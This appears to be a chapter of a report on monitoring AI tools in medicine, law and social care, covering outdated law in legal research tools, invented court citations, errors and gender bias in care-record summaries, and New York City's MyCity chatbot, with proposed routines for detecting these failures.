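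Even in radiology, most AI systems in use lack robust performance monitoring, according to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026). *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of AI governance with a focus on US hospitals and also concluded that continuous surveillance is underused.

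The earlier figure, that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a surveillance plan, counts tools rather than hospitals, and a hospital may monitor a tool that came without a plan. It also excludes software that is not a registered device, which may include many tools for summarising records.

A lack of money and staff explains much of this. IHI reports that most health systems do not yet have the people or funds for comprehensive monitoring. Running the models behind ChatEHR's chat window cost only about $1,500 a month in late 2025, but Stanford also has data scientists in its IT department, and Shah and colleagues thank 110 other contributors. Those contributors helped build the system as well as check it, but few hospitals could assemble such a team.

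A smaller hospital can start with a single tool. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), first chose measures for its AI scribe. According to UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* page, staff quickly reviewed published measures and agreed on an initial set that was feasible to collect or addressed urgent concerns such as safety, equity and the effect on clinicians' work.

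## Monitoring legal research and advice tools

Lawyers often need the law as it stood on the day something happened, whereas doctors nearly always want the current guideline. A legal tool can therefore go wrong by applying a rule that is too old or too new.

### How legal answers go out of date

Courts change the law by overruling earlier decisions. For thirty years, US judges asked whether an abortion restriction placed an "undue burden" on the patient, a test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. In 2022, the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* and its test.

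Changes to legislation usually take effect on a set date. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) give the example of a German tenant who objects to an eviction notice. Until the end of 2024 the tenant had to sign the objection by hand, but since 1 January 2025 an email has been enough.

When a law changes, the old rule may still govern earlier events. In August 2017, Germany began to let police order a blood test for a suspected drunk driver without asking a judge. A court reviewing a test from March 2017 must apply the earlier rule, whatever year it hears the case.

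Rules also differ by place. Alabama can recover overpaid food benefits from a person's unemployment payments, while Alaska has no such power.

These changes are common. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 51% cited at least one law that parliament had since amended or repealed. Many amendments alter only the wording, so this figure overstates how many answers would change.

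### Why retrieval can return superseded law

Most retrieval systems select text that resembles the question, and overruling a judgment does not change that resemblance. Legal databases keep overruled judgments because lawyers still need them. Judges also still describe them in later opinions.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) describes an error by Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool from LexisNexis. The tool applied the undue burden test, which it took from a description of the overruled *Casey* decision in a real case that no court had overturned. The tool linked to that later case, so a lawyer who checked only whether the linked case was still valid would have missed the mistake.

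Finding current sources doesn't always help. Ask Practical Law AI, from Thomson Reuters, also applied the test, even though the three articles it cited all discussed the reversal of *Casey* and one mentioned the overturning of *Roe* in its title.

### What citators can and cannot catch

A citator tracks how later courts have treated a case and warns lawyers when it is no longer good law. KeyCite, the citator in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database, marks such cases with a red flag. But the flag is attached to the case, so lawyers can miss it when an AI answer repeats an overruled rule without citing the case it came from.

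Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's AI tool made this problem worse. In one answer, it correctly stated a rule about the powers of certain courts, then added an exception with no citation. The exception's wording came from a Missouri case that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. They think the tool may have written its answer first and then left out citations to red-flagged cases. If so, the citator's red flag removed the citation, which was the reader's best clue to the error, but left the false statement in place. This is an inference, because Thomson Reuters publishes little about how the tool works.

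A language model could do some of a citator's work by reading new judgments. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions that overruled earlier cases, and asked them to name those cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro named all of them for 73% of the 236 opinions and GPT-5 for 71%. Some answers named only one of two overruled cases, and others named a case that the opinion merely discussed. GPT-5 was right for 82% of the opinions since 1954 but only 35% of those before 1882. Newer models may do better, but a tool that builds its own citator this way needs testing on old cases as well as recent ones.

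Statutes need similar upkeep, because an amending act often gives only instructions, such as "replace 'two' with 'three' in section 5", which someone has to apply to the existing text. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a study in which language models produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. Some of the inexact versions may have differed only trivially, but a lawyer can't know that without comparing them with the correct text.

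### Tests of commercial research tools

Magesh and colleagues ran the first systematic test of commercial legal research tools in spring 2024, after vendors had advertised that retrieval almost eliminated invented answers. They put 202 questions to three products and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said.

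Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of questions, and Westlaw's tool did so on 33%. Depending on the product, 23% to 38% of the hallucinated answers relied on a source that did not apply, because it came from the wrong jurisdiction or court, concerned another statute, or was no longer good law.

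The questions were deliberately hard, so these rates don't describe everyday use. They are also out of date. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) says the study seems to have tested older versions of the products, and Magesh and colleagues saw answers change while they were still collecting them.

More recent results vary widely. In July 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 US legal research questions from large law firms. Lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. Graders who did not know who or what had produced each answer gave the AI products overall scores of 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. On questions that needed the latest information, ChatGPT, which searched the web, cited better sources than the specialist products, which often search only their own databases. The AI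 products scored 14 points lower on average on questions involving more than one jurisdiction, but there were only 14 such questions.

Neither LexisNexis nor Westlaw took part. Vendors had to agree to the test and could withdraw before publication, so the participants may be better than the market as a whole.

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested the two market leaders on a harder task, asking 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law across the US states. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the context. Lexis+ AI changed its answer in 12 of 24 comparisons when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all of them.

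STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers helped build, scored 83%. Some of its errors came from expired rules that remain in the published code. For example, it reported that Michigan uses a method of calculating benefits that applies only to claims from before October 2000. That rule has not been deleted from the official code, so a filter that removes repealed sections would not catch it.

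None of these studies repeated its questions after a change in the law, so they show how good the tools were when tested but not how quickly the tools adapt.

### Tests with dated questions

Prior and colleagues came closer to measuring this. They had a language model write questions about six German statutes. Each question's facts included a date, so the right answer depended on which version of the law applied. Legal experts accepted 312 of the 697 questions. They rejected the others mostly because the amendment was only editorial, the answer was the same under both versions, or the model's own answer was wrong.

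The table covers 115 questions about amendments that took effect after the models' training data ended. The figures are the shares of answers to which an LLM judge gave full marks.

| What the model could use | ChatGPT-5.1: right conclusion | ChatGPT-5.1: right version | Claude Sonnet 3.7: right conclusion | Claude Sonnet 3.7: right version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its weights only | 40% | 14% | 24% | 5% |
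| Web search | 47% | 17% | 63% | 56% |
| Statutes filtered by date | 83% | 75% | 87% | 70% |

The gap between the two measures matters for monitoring because many legal questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model can reach the right conclusion by luck while applying the wrong law. When it worked from its weights, ChatGPT-5.1 did not get full marks for its reasoning on any question.

Filtering by date was much more reliable than web search. The software found the date in the question and searched only the versions of the law in force on that day. This was easy in the test because every question contained a date, but a real client may not say when something happened, or may mention several dates.

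Models also make the opposite mistake, applying new law to events that older law still governs. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Chinese civil judgments from the years after a new Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. The models had to choose the provisions that governed each dispute. All nine scored above 70% when the new code applied and below 25% when the older statutes still did. In most errors, the model applied the new code to earlier events.

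The models' errors did not come mainly from ignorance of the old law, since they identified which statute a provision came from at least 88% of the time. A hint to choose the version by date raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on older disputes from about 13% to about 50%, but Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 2% to about 11%. An instruction that helps one model may therefore do little once the provider replaces that model.

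Checking citations would not reveal these errors, because a section usually keeps its number when its text changes. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models the right section of Thai law, in either the version in force at the time or today's version. Today's text lowered the models' scores by 0.45 on a ten-point scale where the rule had changed, but made no difference where only the wording had changed. The models' scores for citing the right sections did not show the problem. They also reviewed 53 legal benchmarks and found none that graded models on which version of the law they applied.

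### Invented citations in court

The best-known errors of legal AI are citations to cases that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions involving such citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025. By 10 October 2026 it had tripled to 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal software company.

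Some of these cases involve experienced lawyers. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post quoting the Guardian, describes a senior English prosecutor who cited an imaginary precedent, apparently from an AI answer in an internet search. An invented case is the easiest legal error to find, because anyone who looks it up will find that it doesn't exist. Lawyers who miss it have probably not opened the source, and they are even less likely to notice that a real case has lost its authority.

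Lawyers can also stop checking too early. In a Delaware case described in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), a lawyer removed fabricated quotation marks from a brief but left in the false statements of law. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reported that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite real cases but describe them inaccurately.

The rising count does not show that legal tools are getting worse. beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* quotes Charlotin explaining that the database tracks decisions, not all the fake citations in court filings. The count can grow because more people use AI, judges and opponents check more often, or more decisions reach the database. Suppose AI-assisted filings rise from 100,000 to 400,000 a year while the share with an invented case falls from 0.5% to 0.4%. Filings with an invented case would still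 rise from 500 to 1,600. These errors also do not come from changes in the law, because an invented case was never good law.

It is sometimes unclear whether AI caused an error. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that another tracker listed a Nebraska case as an AI incident, although the lawyer denied using AI to write the passage and the court did not establish where the two fictitious citations came from.

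### What lawyers must check

The Nebraska Supreme Court didn't need to settle that question, because lawyers must verify their authorities whether or not they use AI. It struck the citations and the arguments based on them, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel.

In the US, lawyers' general duties of competence, confidentiality, honesty with courts and supervision already cover AI tools. Some courts have added specific rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new Florida requirement to verify that authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited". This check alone isn't enough, because an overruled case can pass it. Competence also requires lawyers to confirm that a case is still good law on the point in question and applies to the place and date of the dispute.

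Lawyers also need to know how far they can rely on a tool. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that they can't yet learn this from published research, because studies appear slowly, measure different tasks and describe products at one moment. A firm therefore has to test its tool to find out whether it keeps up with changes in the law.

### A monitoring routine based on known changes

Law offers an advantage that medicine often lacks, since a legislature usually announces in advance the day on which a rule will change. A deployer can prepare its test before that day:

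1. Each month, list the coming changes that affect the firm's work, with their start dates.
2. For each change, write questions about events on the day of the test. The right answer to these will switch when the new rule starts.
3. Write matching questions about events before the change, for which the old rule will remain correct.
4. Add questions that the change does not affect, such as the same facts in a neighbouring jurisdiction.
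5. Run all of them shortly before the change, the day after it and every two weeks until the results settle. Record the tool's version and which rule each answer applied.

The main measure is the share of new events that the tool still decides under the old law:

$$\text{old-law share} = \frac{\text{questions about new events answered under the old rule}}{\text{all questions about new events}}$$

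Suppose a law firm works in a country where the notice landlords must give tenants rises from two months to three on 1 October. The firm writes 60 questions of each type. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Date of test | New events answered under the old rule | Earlier events answered under the new rule | Unaffected questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September | 57 (still correct) | 0 | 6 |
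| 2 October | 42 (70%) | 3 (5%) | 6 |
| 16 October | 9 (15%) | 24 (40%) | 7 |
| 30 October | 3 (5%) | 3 (5%) | 6 |

On 2 October the tool still applied the old rule to 70% of new events. The firm then replaced the old statute in the document store with the new one. By 16 October the replacement had fixed most answers about new events, but the tool had begun to apply the new three-month rule to notices from before the change. Total wrong answers fell from 51 to 40, so a chart of overall accuracy would have shown only an improvement.

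The hospital could safely remove its old heart surgery guideline from the searchable store, but the law firm needs both the old and new versions of the law. The firm put the old text back, labelled each version with the dates on which it applied, and set the tool to search by the date of the event. If staff had asked 50 questions a week about new notices during the first two weeks, and the share of answers based on the old law had stayed at 70%, about 70 answers would have relied on the wrong rule. The firm can use its log to find those answers.

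Asking 60 questions about one amendment shows only how the tool handles that amendment. To estimate how quickly the tool usually adapts to legal changes, the firm would learn more by asking two questions about each of 30 changes.

Court decisions are harder to prepare for because nobody knows the outcome beforehand. The firm can watch for appeals that threaten an important precedent, write the questions early and draft an answer for each likely outcome. When the court rules, an expert chooses the answer that matches the ruling, or writes a new one if the ruling is unexpected.

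The questions also go out of date. Two years after Akarajaradwong and colleagues built an earlier test from Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code, 2.3% of its citations no longer matched the law. So the firm has to keep its answers up to date, as the hospital does with its reference set.

### Confidential files, disputed answers and late outcomes

Dated questions use invented facts, so the firm can share them with a vendor or other firms without exposing a client. But these questions can't test how the tool handles real files, in which the decisive date may be in the fortieth email. To test that, the firm's own lawyers have to review a random sample of the tool's answers to real queries. The lawyers can keep the files inside the firm and give the vendor only the type of error, the tool's version and the legal source involved.

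The reviewers won't always agree. In the Stanford study, two experts who graded the same answers independently chose the same category 85% of the time. Prior and colleagues compared their LLM judge with a legal expert using kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.86 for whether the conclusion was right but only 0.55 for whether the answer cited the right provisions. A firm that relies on an LLM judge should therefore have people check the citations.

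Official answer keys can be wrong too. Afane and colleagues took their key from a survey that government lawyers spend more than six months compiling. The researchers examined 181 of STARA's apparent errors and found that 135 were provisions the lawyers had missed. Correcting the key raised STARA's measured accuracy from 83% to 92%. Where the law is unsettled, the key should accept any answer that explains the disagreement and count a confident answer for one side as an error.

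Court results come too late to serve as a warning. A flaw in a will may be discovered only after the client dies, and most advice never reaches a judge. Losing a case later doesn't prove that the advice was bad, because the court may have changed the law in the meantime. Corrections from supervising lawyers, opponents and court staff come sooner but, like doctors' reports of bad drafts, cover only the errors that somebody noticed.

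### People without a lawyer

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. They often turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer, so nobody qualified reads the answer before they act on it. Free Law Project, the nonprofit Hicks writes for, offers free tools for checking AI's work against court records. These tools can expose an invented case, but a person without training may still fail to recognise an argument that harms their position.

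A public advice service therefore needs stricter monitoring than a law firm using the same model. It can't count on users to report errors, because a tenant who wrongly believes that an email is invalid may move out. Lawyers should review a random sample of its answers, with extra reviews after each change in the law. Before answering, the service should ask where and when the events happened, and refer the person to a human adviser if the date is close to a change in the law. Some of its dated test questions should omit the date or place, to check whether the tool asks for the missing fact or guesses.

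## Monitoring social work and public benefits tools

When a social worker uses a language model to write up a home visit, the text can affect what care the person described receives or whether their children stay with them. That person may never see the text, whereas a tenant who asks a free advice service about an eviction notice at least sees the answer.

### Current uses

UK councils have taken up transcription tools quickly. These tools record a visit or meeting, transcribe it and draft a case note or assessment, which the social worker checks and files. Parker (2026) reports in *Scribe and prejudice?* that 85 local authorities used one such tool in 2025.

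Other tools answer questions. Staff at Peterborough council built an assistant on the knowledge of one experienced occupational therapist, and it has answered more than 1,200 questions, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). The assistant will go out of date unless the therapist or a successor keeps correcting it. Agencies also put chatbots on public websites to explain official rules. A model can also help caseworkers by comparing an application with the eligibility rules for a benefit, a use that can fall under the EU's rules for high-risk AI.

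The department's announcement accompanied England's first guidance on AI across children's and adults' social care, which is not legally binding. The announcement cites results from councils that are mostly about time. In a pilot in Swindon, the time to write up a care assessment fell from 4 hours to 1.5, and the conversation with the person being assessed fell from 90 minutes to 30. The shorter conversations could mean that staff no longer paused to take notes or that people had less chance to explain what they needed, and measuring time can't distinguish between these explanations.

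### Why errors stay in the record

Reviewers at the invented hospital can compare a draft with prescriptions and test results, but the summary of a home visit may be the only written account of what anyone said. Colleagues who take over the case, managers who allocate care and sometimes judges rely on it. The person it describes may not read it until years later, if at all.

A recording could settle a dispute, but some tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard. *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning from Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE that if a summary wrongly records that a parent had suicidal thoughts, and the council relies on it in court, the parent can deny it but can't prove it wrong. A parent can also falsely dispute an accurate record once the audio has gone. Lefley adds that some tools use a language model to fill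 gaps where the sound is poor, which makes plausible inventions more likely.

Reviewers also have only those 30 days to compare a summary with the recording before it is deleted. A council could choose a random sample of visits each month and, with people's agreement, keep those recordings until a second social worker has checked the summaries against them. If 2% of summaries contained a serious invention, 30 checks a month would have a 45% chance of finding at least one in a month and an 84% chance over three months.

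### What councils measured and what workers found

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied these tools at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. The fieldwork ran from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for social care. Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, describes 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, in CELCIS's webinar transcript *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

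Most of the workers welcomed the tools. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. But they had also found serious errors. One draft described suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned, and the worker removed the description before filing the document. Other drafts contained the wrong people's names, or described children in language that one worker called "horrific". Some included details about the weather or a family's pets, which distracted from the parents' fights that were distressing a child. A check for false statements would miss these irrelevant details, because they could all be true.

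Some workers read a draft for two minutes before filing it, while others checked it line by line and saved no time. Nobody reported leaving AI errors in their own records, but people had seen apparent AI errors in their colleagues' records. Some of the workers who trusted their own checking must therefore have been wrong, unless the colleagues who made those errors were all outside the study.

Neither the interviews nor most councils' evaluations can show how often errors reach the record. Councils had often bought the tools to cope with scarce resources, so they mainly measured efficiency. A few with larger digital teams ran thorough evaluations and involved people with experience of care. Parker describes "light-touch" pilots at other councils and says councils have no detailed comparison of the tools' accuracy and bias.

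The council in Dumfries and Galloway, Scotland, has this gap despite its precautions. Its pilot found that the tool saved each worker up to nine hours a week. The council has since trained 1,100 staff, about 300 of whom use the tool regularly. Staff must edit every note, and managers carry out additional checks. The council also plans to repeat an earlier study of how staff spend their time, which can show whether the savings last but not whether the notes are correct.

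The gap remained in summer 2026. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) summarises discussions with suppliers, sector bodies and council staff, who asked for consistent ways to measure accuracy, benefit and equity. They also wanted to know what meaningful human review looks like in a busy team. The report is a briefing, not a formal evaluation.

The public also cares about that review. Meers, Leishman, Salter and colleagues (2026) studied attitudes to these tools in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*. In a survey experiment that Meers described at the webinar, carers in England read about a care assessment. Their ratings fell sharply when the description didn't mention a social worker checking the AI's summary. A council that promises this check should therefore find out whether it happens, for example by recording how long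 staff spend on each draft and comparing a sample of filed notes with the audio.

### Gender differences in care summaries

Even careful checking of individual summaries can miss a bias that appears only across many of them. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), a London School of Economics study, looked for this kind of bias using real descriptions of the needs of 617 older people. The descriptions came from a London council and were written between 2010 and 2020.

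Rickman made a male and a female version of each description, identical except for gender, and left out cases where gender mattered, such as those involving a mastectomy or domestic violence. Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Two were BART and T5, both from 2019, and the others were Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, small open-weight models from 2024.

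Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences. BART and T5 showed some, and Gemma showed the most:

| Term in Gemma's summaries | Female versions | Male versions |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

Each column covers 3,702 summaries, so summaries contained about 3.9 physical health terms on average for women and 4.1 for men. A social worker reading one case at a time could not notice that difference. Some pairs differed far more. In one, the man's summary included "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's had "subsequent health complications".

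The differences came mainly from what the models left out. Rickman checked every summary for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented mentions across all four models. The woman's summary could therefore be accurate and still make her needs look smaller, which matters because councils allocate care by need. The study counted words and did not test whether care managers would make different decisions. It also used short texts from one area, while real case files can cover decades.

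The study's side results on automatic measures of tone matter to any council planning a similar test. Rickman tried three measures on the original descriptions and dropped one because it scored the male and female versions differently although only the gender had changed. The other two hardly agreed with each other on the summaries, so the word counts showed more clearly what had changed.

The models are now old. Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care* reports Google's response that Gemma was already in its third generation. Newer versions of Gemma may still be biased, and Llama 3's good result may not hold for its successors, or even for other texts, since Rickman cites work that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia material. Later paired-input tests, such as those on pain treatment described earlier, cover newer models but not care records.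 Rickman has published the code and about 400 artificial case notes, on which Gemma and Llama 3 gave similar results. A supplier could rerun the test on those notes whenever it changes its model, and a council could repeat it on its own records.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

Anyone can test a public chatbot, so its errors are easier to find than those in private case notes. In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners with official rules. It was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 city web pages, according to THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

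In March 2024, journalists from The Markup and THE CITY asked the chatbot questions with known answers. HackerNoon's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, which reprints their investigation, reports that the chatbot said a restaurant could refuse cash, although a 2020 city law requires businesses to accept it. The chatbot also gave landlords wrong advice about tenants with housing vouchers. Wilkins's *Fight City Hall* quotes an answer in which it told an employer that taking a share of workers' tips was allowed, contradicting the information it had just given.

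The law was already three years old when the chatbot launched, so drift does not explain the answer about cash. The city could have found the fault before launch by testing the chatbot on a short list of similar questions, and could then have rerun the list every week.

The city left the chatbot online. Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reported that Mayor Eric Adams conceded its answers were "wrong in some areas". The city added a notice telling users to check answers against the linked pages and not to treat them as legal advice. But a shop owner who could easily check the rules would have less need of a chatbot. The notice also did not help the waiter who lost tips or the tenant turned away by a landlord, since neither had used the chatbot or had any reason to complain about it.

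In January 2026, 22 months after the investigation, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would end the chatbot, mainly to save money. He said it cost about half a million dollars. On 30 January, The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) reported that the city had not yet set a date for taking it down. VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC’s Troubled Chatbot* describes it as already discontinued.

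### Appeals, complaints and corrected records

Few agencies can afford enough specialists to review hundreds of outputs a month. They do, however, already collect other evidence of mistakes:

| Signal | Usual delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' edits to drafts | Hours or days | Errors that a hurried worker doesn't notice |
| Corrections requested by the person | Days if the agency sends a copy, possibly years if not | People who can't read the record or are afraid to challenge it |
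| Complaints | Weeks or months | People who don't know that a tool was involved |
| Appeals and overturned decisions | Months | People who give up, and errors in the applicant's favour |

Corrections from the people concerned may be the most useful addition. Guillaud (2026), in *La transcription automatique en ses limites*, describes a warning from Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, about tools that write up medical consultations. Patients often spotted the errors, and the watchdog wanted a route for reporting and correcting them. Guillaud adds that the UK's medicines regulator has decided not to classify these tools as medical devices, which makes the need greater. A council could send people their summary in their own language within a week of a visit, while the audio still exists. It would need another route, such as an independent advocate, for young children and people with advanced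 dementia.

A change to SNAP, the US food benefits program, shows how slow appeals can be. Many adults can receive SNAP for only three months in three years unless they work, train or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month. In July 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act raised the upper age for this limit from 54 to 64.

A state's chatbot might still use the old limit and, on 1 December 2025, tell a 58-year-old woman without a job that the work rule doesn't apply to her. Her benefits would stop at the end of February. She would have 90 days to request a hearing and the state would then have 60 days to decide, so the decision could come in late July, almost eight months after the wrong answer. She would probably lose because the state had applied the new law correctly, and the chatbot's mistake would then never appear among the overturned decisions.

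If a caseworker's tool made the same mistake, the recipient would keep getting the benefits and have no reason to appeal. The state might discover the overpayment much later and ask her to repay it. A chatbot that wrongly tells people they don't qualify leaves even less evidence, because someone who never applies has no decision to appeal.

Appeals can also mislead an agency that compares error rates between groups. Suppose a tool wrongly refuses 100 fluent English speakers and 100 people who speak little English, from equal numbers of applicants. If 20 of the fluent speakers appeal and win, but only 5 of the others do, the tool appears to make four times as many mistakes about fluent speakers. The agency could correct this by reviewing a random sample of refusals from each group, whether or not anyone appealed.

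US states already review random samples of SNAP cases, including refusals and terminations. If they recorded which tool and version the caseworker used, they could use these reviews to find faulty tools without waiting for appeals. The reviews would still miss bad advice that a chatbot gave to people who never applied, so agencies would also need to sample chatbot conversations.

Dated test questions like the law firm's would be faster than any of these signals. In an afternoon, a benefits specialist could write questions about people aged 54, 58 and 65. Only the answer for the 58-year-old should change when the new rule takes effect.
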